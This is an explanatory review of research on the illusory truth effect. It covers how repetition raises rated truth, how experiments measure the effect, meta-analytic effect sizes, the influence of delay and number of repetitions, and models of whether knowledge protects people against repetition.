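# The Illusory Truth Effect: Repetition as Influence Without New Evidence

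## What is the illusory truth effect, and how is it measured?

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer because they have encountered it before. Psychologists also call it the truth effect or the repetition-induced truth effect. The first encounter need not include any argument for the statement. In most experiments, reading it once in a list of trivia slightly raises its average truth rating. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* traces interest in repetition and belief to a survey that predates these experiments, in which Allport and Lepkin found that people more readily believed rumours they had heard before than unfamiliar ones. Such a survey cannot separate the effect of repetition from other causes, since the more believable rumours may have travelled further. To isolate repetition, researchers have to choose which statements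 people see twice.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The students rated another list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Some statements appeared in every session and the rest only once. They came from fields such as politics, sports and the arts, and were plausible, but not things most students would know. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give as examples "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent.

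On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the recurring statements rose from 4.2 in the first session to 4.6 in the second and 4.7 in the third, while ratings of the other statements stayed flat. The recurring false statements rose as well as the true ones, which would not have happened if students had simply looked up the answers in the two weeks between sessions. A student who checked the capybara statement, for example, would have rated it lower the next time. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people "apparently" use how often they have met a plausible statement as a criterion for whether it fits the facts, which their title calls "referential validity".

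### The standard design

Later researchers have repeated the experiment with variations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) collected 182 studies from 1977 to 2025. A typical study has an exposure phase, a delay and a test phase.

In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a set of statements and usually do a small task with each. In their first experiment, Hassan and Barber showed each of 50 trivia statements for four seconds and asked how interesting it was. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr asked British participants to sort statements by topic. These tasks get people to process each statement without having to judge its truth. The students in the 1977 study, by contrast, judged truth from the first session, and later work suggests this tends to shrink the effect.

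The delay between exposure and test can range from none to several months. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2023) had participants play Tetris for five minutes during the delay.

In the test phase, participants rate the truth of old and new statements, mixed at random. Riesthuis and Woods used 63 statements, of which 27 were old. They had also included 36 statements in the first list that did not reappear, to make the repeats harder to spot. Most studies use a scale of six or seven points, with "definitely false" or "not truthful" at the bottom. Others ask for a plain true or false. In the experiments that *The illusory certainty* reanalyses, participants first chose between true and false and then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The format seems to make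 little difference. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between two-way answers, rating scales and 100-point sliders, although only six of their 366 effect sizes came from sliders.

Researchers measure the effect by subtracting the average rating of new statements from the average rating of repeated ones. Henderson and colleagues analysed data from 567 people and found average ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones on a seven-point scale, averaged over four delays. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the average rating moved from almost undecided to leaning slightly towards true. These averages don't show whether most people's ratings moved a little or a few people's moved a lot.

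The subtraction isolates the effect of repetition only if the old and new statements are equally believable to begin with. Researchers arrange this by counterbalancing, or rotating the statements so that one participant's old item is another's new one. Hassan and Barber divided 100 statements into ten sets of ten and wrote ten versions of the experiment, so that across all participants each set served equally often as old and as new. Without the rotation, if unusually plausible statements happened to land in the exposure phase, their higher ratings would look like an illusory truth effect.

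Researchers look for claims that few people can check from memory, and they run pretests to find them. Nearly everyone would give "Paris is the capital of France" the top rating on first sight, so repetition could not raise it. If everyone knows a statement is false, repetition has to work against that knowledge. Ye and colleagues describe ambiguous statements, whose truth participants are unlikely to know, and neutral statements, which come in a true and a false version that people are equally likely to rate as true. Pretesting is sometimes incomplete, and Hassan and Barber had norming data for only 66 of their 100 statements and relied on their own judgement for the other 34. Because the standard experiment uses obscure trivia, it measures the effect where people have the least prior knowledge or opinion to counter it. A large effect there does not guarantee one for claims on which people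 already hold a view.

Researchers can score such an experiment in two ways. The between-items comparison, described above, measures the difference between ratings of old and new statements at test. The within-items comparison measures how each statement's rating has changed since participants first rated it. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021), a catalogue of the literature, found both in use. The within-items score holds the wording constant, but it requires a truth rating at the first exposure, and a participant who remembers giving a 4 may repeat it. The between-items score avoids this problem, but the gap between old and new statements can widen either because ratings of old statements rise or because ratings of new ones, seen next to familiar statements, fall. The 1977 experiment had the data for both comparisons,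 and its ratings of new statements did not fall.

An earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Dechêne and colleagues found a smaller effect for within-items comparisons (0.39) than for between-items comparisons (0.53), in units that the next paragraphs explain. Because most studies since 2006 have used the between-items comparison, Ye and colleagues left within-items studies out of their meta-analysis.

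### What the effect sizes mean

A gap of 0.38 points on a seven-point scale cannot be compared directly with a gap of 0.73 on a six-point scale, or with a change in the share of people who answer "true". Researchers therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary around their average, to get the standardised effect size, *d*. A variant, *g*, includes a small correction for small samples, but for most purposes the two can be interpreted the same way.

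In an invented example, new statements average 3.5 on a six-point scale and repeated ones average 3.9, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Then *d* is 0.4 divided by 1.0, or 0.4. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. With the same 0.4-point gap and a standard deviation of 2.0, *d* would be only 0.2. By a loose convention in psychology, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The pooled estimate of Ye and colleagues is 0.37 after a correction for missing small studies with weak results.

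The effect size *d* divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, but the choice of standard deviation varies. Hassan and Barber report average ratings of 4.49 for repeated statements and 3.76 for new ones, a gap of 0.73, and a *d* of 1.00. The repeated statements had appeared between one and nine times, which makes the gap larger than a single exposure would. The standard deviations of people's average ratings were 0.60 for repeated statements and 0.67 for new ones, and dividing by those would give a *d* of roughly 1.15. The published figure instead matches dividing by the standard deviation of the individual gaps between each person's ratings of repeated and new statements, a version many papers write as *d*z. It grows when people's ratings shift by similar amounts, even if each shift is tiny.

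Standardised effect sizes can mislead when readers compare them across experiments. Henderson, Simons and Barr estimated that a tenth of a point on their seven-point scale corresponds to a *d*z of about 0.34, while Riesthuis and Woods, also using a seven-point scale, put two tenths of a point at only 0.21. In their catalogue, Henderson and colleagues explain that the standard deviation depends on how many statements each person rates, what kind they are and how wide the scale is. They abandoned a planned meta-analysis partly because many older papers had not reported the standard deviation. It was also missing from 23 of the 51 studies that Dechêne and colleagues pooled, so they had to estimate it from the other studies. Where a paper gives the difference between repeated and new statements in scale points, that number is usually easier to interpret.

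### What "no new evidence" means

The word "illusory" carries a claim: that the second meeting gave people no good reason to raise their rating. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief after an observation, makes the claim exact. Write E for the observation. The rule gives one line for the possibility that the statement is true and another for the possibility that it is false:

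P(true | E) = P(E | true) × P(true) / P(E)

P(false | E) = P(E | false) × P(false) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing the first line by the second makes P(E) cancel, and what remains is the odds form:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | true) / P(E | false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the statement is true than if it is false. The observation affects the calculation only through this ratio.

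Suppose a reader gives odds of 1 to 1 to the claim that the zipper was invented in Norway. A colleague who knows some clothing history mentions that it was. The reader thinks the colleague would say this with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, and the reader should now be 75 per cent confident. A reader who started at odds of 1 to 9 would reach 3 to 9, or 25 per cent, from the same remark.

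In a counterbalanced experiment with true and false statements, repetition gives participants no new evidence that a claim is true. The rotation determines which claims are repeated, regardless of their truth. If half the participants see a given claim as an old item, the probability of seeing it again is 0.5 whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the claim is true don't change. Participants do learn that the claim was on last week's list, but this has no bearing on whether it is true. They may also think that researchers seldom print completely made-up claims, which would be a reason to rate claims above the midpoint. That reason applies equally to new and repeated claims, so it can't explain a difference in their ratings.

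Putting the size of the departure in the same terms requires a large assumption, that the seven-point scale runs evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The shift from 4.14 to 4.52 would then be a rise from about 52 to about 59 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3. Nobody told the participants to use the scale that way, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

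It is disputed whether everyday repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it provides no evidence for or against a statement's truth. Experimenters rotate which statements are repeated, but participants do not know this, and no such rotation happens outside the laboratory. Henderson and colleagues, in their study of delays, hold that repetition alone provides no probative information, yet they also accept that inferring truth from repetition suits a world where most of what people encounter is true. But a high share of true statements raises the starting odds for every statement, new or repeated. For repetition itself to be evidence of truth, true statements must also be repeated more often than false ones.

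Riesthuis and Woods pass on an argument that a true statement is repeated more often than any particular false one. A question of fact has one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who get it right give the same answer, while people who get it wrong give different ones. For example, one statement in their materials credits William Cullen with inventing the refrigerator in 1748. Their false version names Thomas Paine and 1898, but they could have used almost any other name and year. If ten people know the right answer and ten others make ten different mistakes, a listener hears the truth ten times and each error once. The argument depends on the speakers having reached their answers separately, so it doesn't apply to a slogan that appears on every billboard in town because someone paid for the billboards.

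## How large is the effect, and how does it change with more repetitions and more time?

The broadest estimate of how far repetition moves people's ratings is the pooled 0.37 of Ye and colleagues, which draws on 31,184 participants. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.44. It measures the effect of a single repeat, because they left out experiments in which people saw a statement several times before the test phase.

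### The average effect of one repeat

The 0.37 estimate includes a large downward correction. In *Supplementary Information*, Ye, Attali and colleagues list a pooled estimate of 0.57, which appears to come from the same calculation without the correction. A funnel plot, which graphs each result's size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, shows why the correction was made. Large studies are precise, so their results cluster near the top, around the true value. Small studies scatter widely near the bottom, and if researchers publish everything, they scatter about equally to both sides, so the plot looks like an upside-down funnel. In this literature, most small studies are on the right, among the large and statistically significant effects, and few are among the weak or negative ones.

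The most likely explanation for the larger effects in small studies is that many small studies with weak results went unpublished. Small studies can also show larger effects for other reasons, such as stronger procedures. But this alternative is harder to accept because 96 per cent of the studies in Henderson, Westwood and Simons's catalogue of the literature reported a significant effect.

To correct for the asymmetry, Ye and colleagues fitted a line relating effect size to the square of the standard error, a measure of imprecision. They took the line's value at zero error, which represents an infinitely large study, as the corrected estimate. In an invented example, if effects average 0.60 at a squared standard error of 0.02 and 0.48 at 0.01, the line reaches 0.36 at zero. The method becomes less accurate when true effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here, so the estimate of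 0.37 is more uncertain than its interval suggests.

The estimate is also uncertain because some of the data needed to calculate it were missing. When the same people rate both old and new statements, calculating *g* requires the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which Ye and colleagues lacked for 282 of the 366 effect sizes. For 136, they also lacked the standard deviations. They substituted median values from other studies. When they used the lowest and highest values instead, the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44.

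Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, estimated the effect at 0.53 for the same comparison of old with new statements. The newer estimate is much lower, but most of the drop seems to come from the correction, because the uncorrected figure of 0.57 is close to the older one. There is little sign that the effect has weakened in recent studies.

Ye and colleagues also used a checklist for randomised trials to assess the studies. They judged 43 of the 182 to be at low risk of bias and had some concerns about the other 139, mainly because the researchers had not registered their analysis plans in advance. Without a registered plan, readers can't tell whether researchers ran several analyses and reported the most favourable one. The average effect size differed by 0.12 between the two groups of studies, which could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues did not preregister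 their own review either.

The size of a 0.37 effect in scale points depends on the standard deviation used to convert it. The average ratings of Hassan and Barber's participants had a standard deviation of about 0.65 on a six-point scale, which would make the effect about a quarter of a point. The ratings in the study of delays by Henderson and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.4 on a seven-point scale, which would make it about half a point. Henderson and colleagues also collected the raw gaps from 17 studies that had appeared since 2010 and used six- or seven-point scales. The gaps ranged from 0.13 to 1.30 points and averaged 0.45.

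Repetition would produce a gap of 0.45 if it raised the ratings of 45 statements in every 100 by one point, say from "possibly false" to "possibly true", and left the other 55 unchanged.

### How widely the effect varies

The interval from 0.30 to 0.44 is for the average effect, and results vary much more from one experiment to another. Ye and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between studies, which together give a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the true effects followed a bell curve centred on 0.37 with that standard deviation, about 95 per cent would fall between −0.5 and 1.25, and about one in five would be below zero.

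Some of the spread comes from 40 of the 366 effect sizes, which were measured in conditions where participants saw a sign that the statement was false and were slightly negative on average. Some of it may arise because the effects are divided by standard deviations that differ from study to study. The features Ye and colleagues coded, such as the type of statement and the task in the exposure phase, accounted for 37 per cent of the variance between studies.

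The repetition apparently doesn't have to be word for word. The average effect was 0.36 when the test phase repeated a statement verbatim and 0.63 when it repeated only the gist. Paraphrase probably doesn't strengthen the effect, since the difference was not statistically reliable and only 16 effect sizes come from paraphrases, but there is no sign that it weakens the effect either. The average effect also didn't differ reliably between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33).

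The type of material mattered more. The average effect was 0.41 for plain statements, mostly trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect may be smaller for headlines because misinformation researchers often use them without first checking that people are unsure about them, or because the look of a social media post puts readers on their guard.

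*The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, August 2026) is relevant to that second possibility. In the study, 165 people read 52 German trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. After five minutes of unrelated tasks, they saw 80 posts laid out like Instagram posts, half of them with statements from the first list. They pressed a key to judge each statement true or false, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. About half the participants saw like counts on the posts.

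Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 6.94. For a typical participant, the fitted model implies that the share of "true" answers rose from about 54 per cent for new statements to about 89 per cent for repeated ones. Confidence rose by 1.34 points, whether or not the answer was correct. Showing like counts did not change the effect of repetition, although people were somewhat less likely to believe posts with few likes than posts with many.

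An odds ratio of 6.94 is equivalent to a *d* of about 1.1 by a common conversion, almost three times the pooled estimate. The short delay and the choice of statements, which had reliably produced the effect in earlier studies, may each explain part of the difference. The result also comes from a single study that was not preregistered, and I would not take the size of the effect as typical of social media.

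The Instagram layout evidently did not make these readers wary, so the weak effect for headlines probably has more to do with their content than their appearance. Stump and colleagues had no group that judged the same statements without the layout, so the layout may still have reduced the effect a little.

### More time between the showings

Dechêne and colleagues found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect. Comparing repeated with new statements, they estimated it at 0.48 when the test came on the same day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. This is odd if the effect depends on memory, since memories fade. But nearly all of these comparisons were between studies that used different people and materials. The few researchers who varied the delay themselves got conflicting results. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after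 a week, while Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week.

Henderson and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a registered report. A journal accepted their plan before they collected the data, so it would have published a null result too. They pretested 240 trivia statements and kept the 128 that people were least sure about. People saw 64 of these in the exposure phase, and each of the four tests mixed 16 of them with 16 new ones. No statement appeared in more than one test, so people were seeing each old statement for the second time when they rated it. Of the 567 people in the analysis, 507 completed all four tests.

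| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Gap (points on a 1–7 scale) | Participants who rated repeated statements higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The gap shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell, while ratings of new statements hardly changed. The effect shrank by almost half after a day, and about a fifth of it remained after a month. A gap of 0.14 points is equivalent to rating one statement in seven a single point higher. Over all four tests, 85 per cent of participants rated repeated statements higher on average than new ones, so the effect does not come from a credulous minority.

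The month-long delay always came last, which is hard to avoid in this design, and by then participants had already rated 96 statements for truth. That practice may have made them more careful. If so, the effect fades more slowly than the table shows. Even so, the study is better evidence about delay than averages across unrelated experiments, because it compares the same people on the same pool of statements.

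The newer averages are compatible with a decline over time. Ye and colleagues report 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. After they adjusted for other differences between studies, however, no steady decline remained. They suspect the influence of delay depends on what people did in the exposure phase, but they could not isolate this with their data.

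### More repetitions

Most experiments repeat a statement only once, but advertisers and politicians usually repeat their claims more often. Hassan and Barber therefore showed statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The statements, all true, appeared in random order in a single session of about an hour, and the test came a week later. The final samples were 51 and 57 people.

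| Showings in the first session | Average truth rating, up to 9 showings | Average truth rating, up to 27 showings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Truth ratings rose most when people who had seen a statement once saw it again in the test, by 0.51 points in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. Increasing the number of showings before the test from one to nine added only another 0.42 and 0.52 points, and going from nine to 27 added 0.09.

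Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of encounters raises truth ratings by the same amount. A logarithmic curve did fit most participants' ratings better than a straight line, but the average ratings level off faster than a logarithm would. In the experiment with up to 27 showings, counting the test itself as an encounter, the first doubling added 0.62 points, each doubling between two and ten encounters added about 0.22, and each doubling beyond ten added about 0.06. These data look more like a plateau after about nine showings than a logarithmic curve, which would keep rising. Participants may also have paid less attention because they were bored after an hour of reading the same trivia on a screen.

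In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel tested repetition in daily life by texting American participants five trivia statements a day for 15 days. Participants replied to each text with a rating of how interesting the statement was. On day 16, they rated the truth of ten key statements, five true and five false, on a six-point scale. They had seen each of these statements 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, including in the final survey. The analysis used data from 435 people.

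Ratings again followed a logarithmic curve better than a straight line, with a slope of 0.251 points. Fazio and colleagues describe this as the gain for each unit of the natural logarithm, but they coded the five view counts as evenly spaced steps, which makes it the gain for each doubling. If so, 16 views would add about one point over a single view, enough to move the average from just below "possibly true" to just below "probably true". (By their description, the gain would be 0.7 points.) True statements started out about 0.9 points ahead of false ones, and repetition raised both equally, so a false statement that people had seen 16 times ended up about as believable as a true one they were seeing for the first time.

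Spreading the messages over the two weeks had the same effect as sending them on consecutive days just before the survey. But the design can't separate spacing from recency, so a benefit from one could have cancelled out a benefit from the other.

Fazio and colleagues also used a computer model of memory to investigate why the curve flattens. The model stores an imperfect copy of a statement at each encounter. At test, the more of these copies resemble the statement, the more familiar and hence the truer it seems. The model could not reproduce the ratings when every encounter left an equally good copy, but it could when later copies were poorer, as would happen if people paid less attention to a message they had already seen. Fazio and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might produce the same flattening.

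Not every study finds gains beyond the first repeat. Arkes, Boehm and Xu asked people to judge statements in six sessions, and ratings rose reliably only from the first session to the second. Hassan and Barber think later gains occurred but were too small to detect from one session to the next. Fazio and colleagues point out that the participants judged truth in every session, which tends to shrink the effect.

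Repeating a claim can also reduce trust in the speaker. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, described by Hassan and Barber, people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, in which the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. According to their statistical model, repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. People have little reason for that suspicion when they read trivia in a list or a text message.

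## Does knowing better protect people?

For a long time, most researchers assumed that the illusory truth effect worked only on claims that people could not check from memory. They expected anyone who knew that a claim was false to rely on that knowledge, however often the claim was repeated. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*.

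Researchers compared statements that most people can judge correctly with statements that few people can. They sorted the statements using norms, which record how many people in earlier studies knew a given fact, and ended the experiment with multiple-choice questions to check what the participants themselves knew. One claim that people should be able to reject from knowledge was "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", which is false because the Pacific is larger. Repetition raised truth ratings for both known and unknown statements. Another false statement from this line of research is that the Minotaur is the one-eyed giant of Greek mythology. People who later identified the giant as a Cyclops still rated the Minotaur statement as truer if they had read it before.

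A correct answer at the end doesn't prove that the person thought of it earlier. Someone may recognise "Cyclops" in a list of options after reading past "Minotaur" ten minutes before without noticing the error. These people may have searched their memory, found nothing and relied on how familiar the statement felt, or they may have relied on familiarity without searching at all.

### Knowledge first or fluency first

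Fazio, Brashier and colleagues wrote a model for each possibility. Both models use three probabilities. K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge and answers correctly. F is the probability that the person relies on processing fluency, how easy a statement feels to take in, and answers "true". G is the probability that the person guesses "true" after doing neither.

In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and turn to fluency only if the search fails:

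P("true" | true statement) = K + (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

P("true" | false statement) = (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

In the fluency-first model, fluency can settle the answer before any search begins:

P("true" | true statement) = F + (1 − F)K + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

P("true" | false statement) = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Some invented values show where they disagree. Suppose K is 0.6, G is 0.4, and F is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones.

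| Share of "true" answers | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| False statements | 16% | 21% | 33% |

The two models make the same predictions for true statements, because knowledge and fluency both lead to the answer "true", so only false statements can show which model is right. If people rely on knowledge first, repetition adds the same five points to truths and falsehoods, and people remain as good as before at telling them apart. If people rely on fluency first, repetition adds more to falsehoods, and people get worse at telling them from truths.

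In their second experiment, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted the answers well but the knowledge-first model did not. They concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know.

Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, questioned that comparison because both models assumed that people know falsehoods as well as truths, with the same value of K for each. If knowledge settles 60 per cent of judgements of true statements but only 40 per cent of judgements of false ones, fluency can influence more judgements of the falsehoods. Repetition will then increase belief in them more, even if knowledge always comes first. With separate values of K, the knowledge-first model fitted the 2015 data well. In that version, knowledge settled about 68 per cent of judgements of known truths and 26 per cent of judgements of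 known falsehoods, although the second figure could be anywhere from 5 to 48 per cent.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) gives a good reason to expect such a difference. A true statement resembles the memory that confirms it, which makes the memory easier to find. The false statement that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the night has less in common with the memory that they sleep during the day. The reader also has to notice that the two conflict, and may fail to.

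Schmidt and Heck then ran three online experiments with 618 German speakers, using 96 trivia statements. In an earlier study, people had judged half of the statements correctly 89 per cent of the time, and accuracy on the other half was close to chance. Before the test phase, Schmidt and Heck told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. This should change how people guess but not what they know, so it gave them another effect to test the models against. In the second and third experiments, participants also earned money for correct answers.

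| Experiment and announced share of true statements | Known falsehoods judged true: new → repeated | Known truths judged true: new → repeated |
|---|---|---|
| First, 30% | 15% → 25% | 71% → 75% |
| First, 70% | 19% → 29% | 73% → 77% |
| Second, 30% | 17% → 21% | 76% → 81% |
| Second, 70% | 27% → 39% | 83% → 87% |
| Third, 25% | 19% → 25% | 76% → 78% |
| Third, 75% | 29% → 44% | 81% → 87% |

Repetition increased acceptance of known falsehoods in every group, and in five of the six groups it did so by more than it increased acceptance of known truths. Even after repetition, between 56 and 79 per cent of the answers to known falsehoods were "false". Knowledge still guided most of these judgements, so it offered some protection, but repetition caused some additional errors.

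"Known" is also a loose label, because it describes what the average person in an earlier study knew. Participants rated these falsehoods "true" 15 to 29 per cent of the time when they first saw them, so some evidently didn't know better, and part of the rise may have come from them.

The new experiments cautiously support the 2015 reading of the order of the two steps. The fluency-first model fitted all three data sets, while the original knowledge-first model fitted only the first. A version of the knowledge-first model with separate values for truths and falsehoods did better, and Schmidt and Heck could not reject it at the strict 1 per cent threshold they had set in advance. When they allowed individuals to differ, that version did better than the fluency-first model in the first two experiments and worse in the third.

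The third experiment offered the largest rewards, and its data are the hardest to explain by unequal knowledge alone. According to the fitted values, knowledge determined 60 per cent of judgements of known truths and 43 per cent of judgements of known falsehoods. Repetition should therefore increase belief in known falsehoods about 1.4 times as much as belief in known truths, but in both groups the increase was more than twice as large.

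F may not measure fluency. Telling people how many statements are true should not affect how easily a repeated one reads. But in the third experiment, F was estimated at 0.26 for people who expected mostly true statements and 0.08 for those who expected mostly false ones. Perhaps both groups noticed that repeated statements felt familiar, but the second group was less willing to rely on that familiarity. Schmidt and Heck add that F may reflect recognition or other effects of having seen the statement before.

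*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* reaches the opposite conclusion about the order. Its reanalysis of existing data sets, which treated knowledge of truths and knowledge of falsehoods separately, did not clearly favor either model. Two new experiments with 324 people then strongly supported the knowledge-first model. The first included plainly implausible falsehoods, because the two models differ most on such claims. In the fluency-first model, repetition persuades a fixed share, F, of the people who would otherwise have answered "false". If F is 0.2, a claim that 2 per cent of people accept on first sight would reach about 22 per cent after a single repeat. That is hard to believe of a really absurd claim, so I doubt that the fluency-first model holds for such claims unless F is much smaller for them.

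The answer may also depend on the person. In *Competing cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) gave people statements that contradicted what they already knew and found that older adults relied on their knowledge. Schmidt and Heck note that this pattern fits the knowledge-first model, and they suggest that future studies test whether the better-fitting model differs from person to person.

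### Claims that nobody believes

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found no difference in rated accuracy between new and repeated statements such as "The earth is a perfect square." They seemed to have found the point at which repetition stops working. Pennycook and Rand later offered a different explanation with Fazio, that repetition had raised belief but the rating scale could not register it.

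Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) assumed that each statement has an underlying plausibility, which can take any value, and that people's impressions of it scatter around that value in a bell curve. In their model, a person answers "true" if their impression exceeds a threshold, and repetition shifts the curve upwards by a fixed amount. A small shift moves many impressions of a moderately plausible statement over the threshold, because many were just below it, but almost no impressions of an absurd statement, because nearly all were far below it.

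Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, turned the simulation into a formula:

P("true") = Φ((p + f − 0.5) / 0.5)

Here p is the plausibility of the statement, f is the shift from repetition (zero for a new statement), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The threshold and the spread are both 0.5. With f at 0.1, one of the values in the original simulations, the formula gives these results:

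| Plausibility p | "True" when new | "True" when repeated | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| −1 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.12 | 1.9 |

In the last row, repetition changes about one answer in 800. An experimenter would need roughly 20,000 answers to new statements and 20,000 to repeated ones to have a good chance of detecting that change. The model therefore predicts a null result for the square Earth in an ordinary experiment, so such a result can't show that the shift was absent.

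Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested whether repetition causes the same underlying shift in belief for plausible and implausible statements. They had 503 people judge 80 statements that ranged from nearly always rejected to nearly always accepted. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by four percentage points on average, with the largest gains near the middle of the range. If the underlying shift is constant, the gains should peak at statements that half of people accept. The peak should fall at less accepted statements if repetition has more effect on implausible ones, and at more accepted statements if it has more effect on plausible ones. The estimated peak was compatible with one half, as expected if the shift is constant.

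Aktepe and Heck showed that this is a weak test. A fourth possibility is that the underlying shift is itself largest for statements of medium plausibility, as the older view held. This would also put the peak close to one half, and if repetition had a small effect, the test would detect the difference only about 12 per cent of the time. Aktepe and Heck therefore fitted all four models to every answer and compared them with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another.

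The data supported the constant-shift model most strongly. They were about 56 times as probable under it as under the middling-plausibility model, and the other two models did far worse. The constant-shift model's advantage was even larger in a second data set, from an experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues.

The constant-shift model's lead in the first data set depends on the choice of prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about how large the effect of repetition is likely to be. Aktepe and Heck had set a different prior for each of the four models so that all of them predicted about the same average effect. When they gave every model the same prior instead, the factor of 56 fell to less than 2, and under one of the priors they tried, the data favoured the rival model. The second data set supported a constant shift whichever prior they used, so most of the evidence for it comes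 from that one experiment.

Whether the effect of repetition is "constant" also depends on the scale. In the table above, the shift is the same in every row by construction, but towards the absurd end the gain in percentage points shrinks while the multiplier of the odds grows. The multiplier also grows towards the other end, and is about 2.0 at a plausibility of 2, where nearly everyone already answers "true". Measured in odds, the unit used in Bayes' rule, repetition therefore has its greatest effect on claims that almost nobody or almost everybody accepts. Aktepe and Heck point out that no experiment can test the exact shape of the curve that links hidden plausibility to answers. The claim that repetition raises belief equally for all statements is therefore partly a claim about a chosen scale. Experimenters can directly observe the gain in percentage points, which is largest for ambiguous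 statements.

A weak effect on absurd falsehoods counts against the fluency-first model, which predicts a large one. But it doesn't show that knowledge blocked the effect, because repetition could shift underlying belief by the same amount for every statement and still barely change the ratings of absurd ones. Aktepe and Heck cite an experiment by Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille in which repetition raised the perceived truth of even highly implausible statements.

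These curves are also averages across people. If 20 per cent of people accept a statement when it is new and 25 per cent when it is repeated, the extra 5 per cent may all be people who were unsure. The curve doesn't show whether repetition affected anyone who was certain that the statement was false.

### Attitudes and ways of thinking

People may defend their opinions more actively than their general knowledge. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that they read claims against their own side more slowly and think of more objections to them. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested whether this resistance protects people against the effect of repetition. In two experiments, they showed Americans a mix of claims about climate and weather, waited 15 minutes and then asked for truth ratings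 from 1 to 6. The main analyses covered 47 and 110 people who accepted climate science.

These people rated sceptical claims lower than claims in line with climate science, which matched their own views, but repetition raised the ratings of both. The average rating of sceptical claims rose from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. The average rating of claims in line with climate science rose from 3.57 to 4.32 in the first and from 3.70 to 4.56 in the second.

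Jiang and colleagues found no reliable difference between these gains and concluded that repetition had a similar effect on both kinds of claim. In each experiment, though, the gain for sceptical claims was about a quarter of a point smaller. The experiments included so few people that they could easily have been unable to detect a modest protective effect of attitudes.

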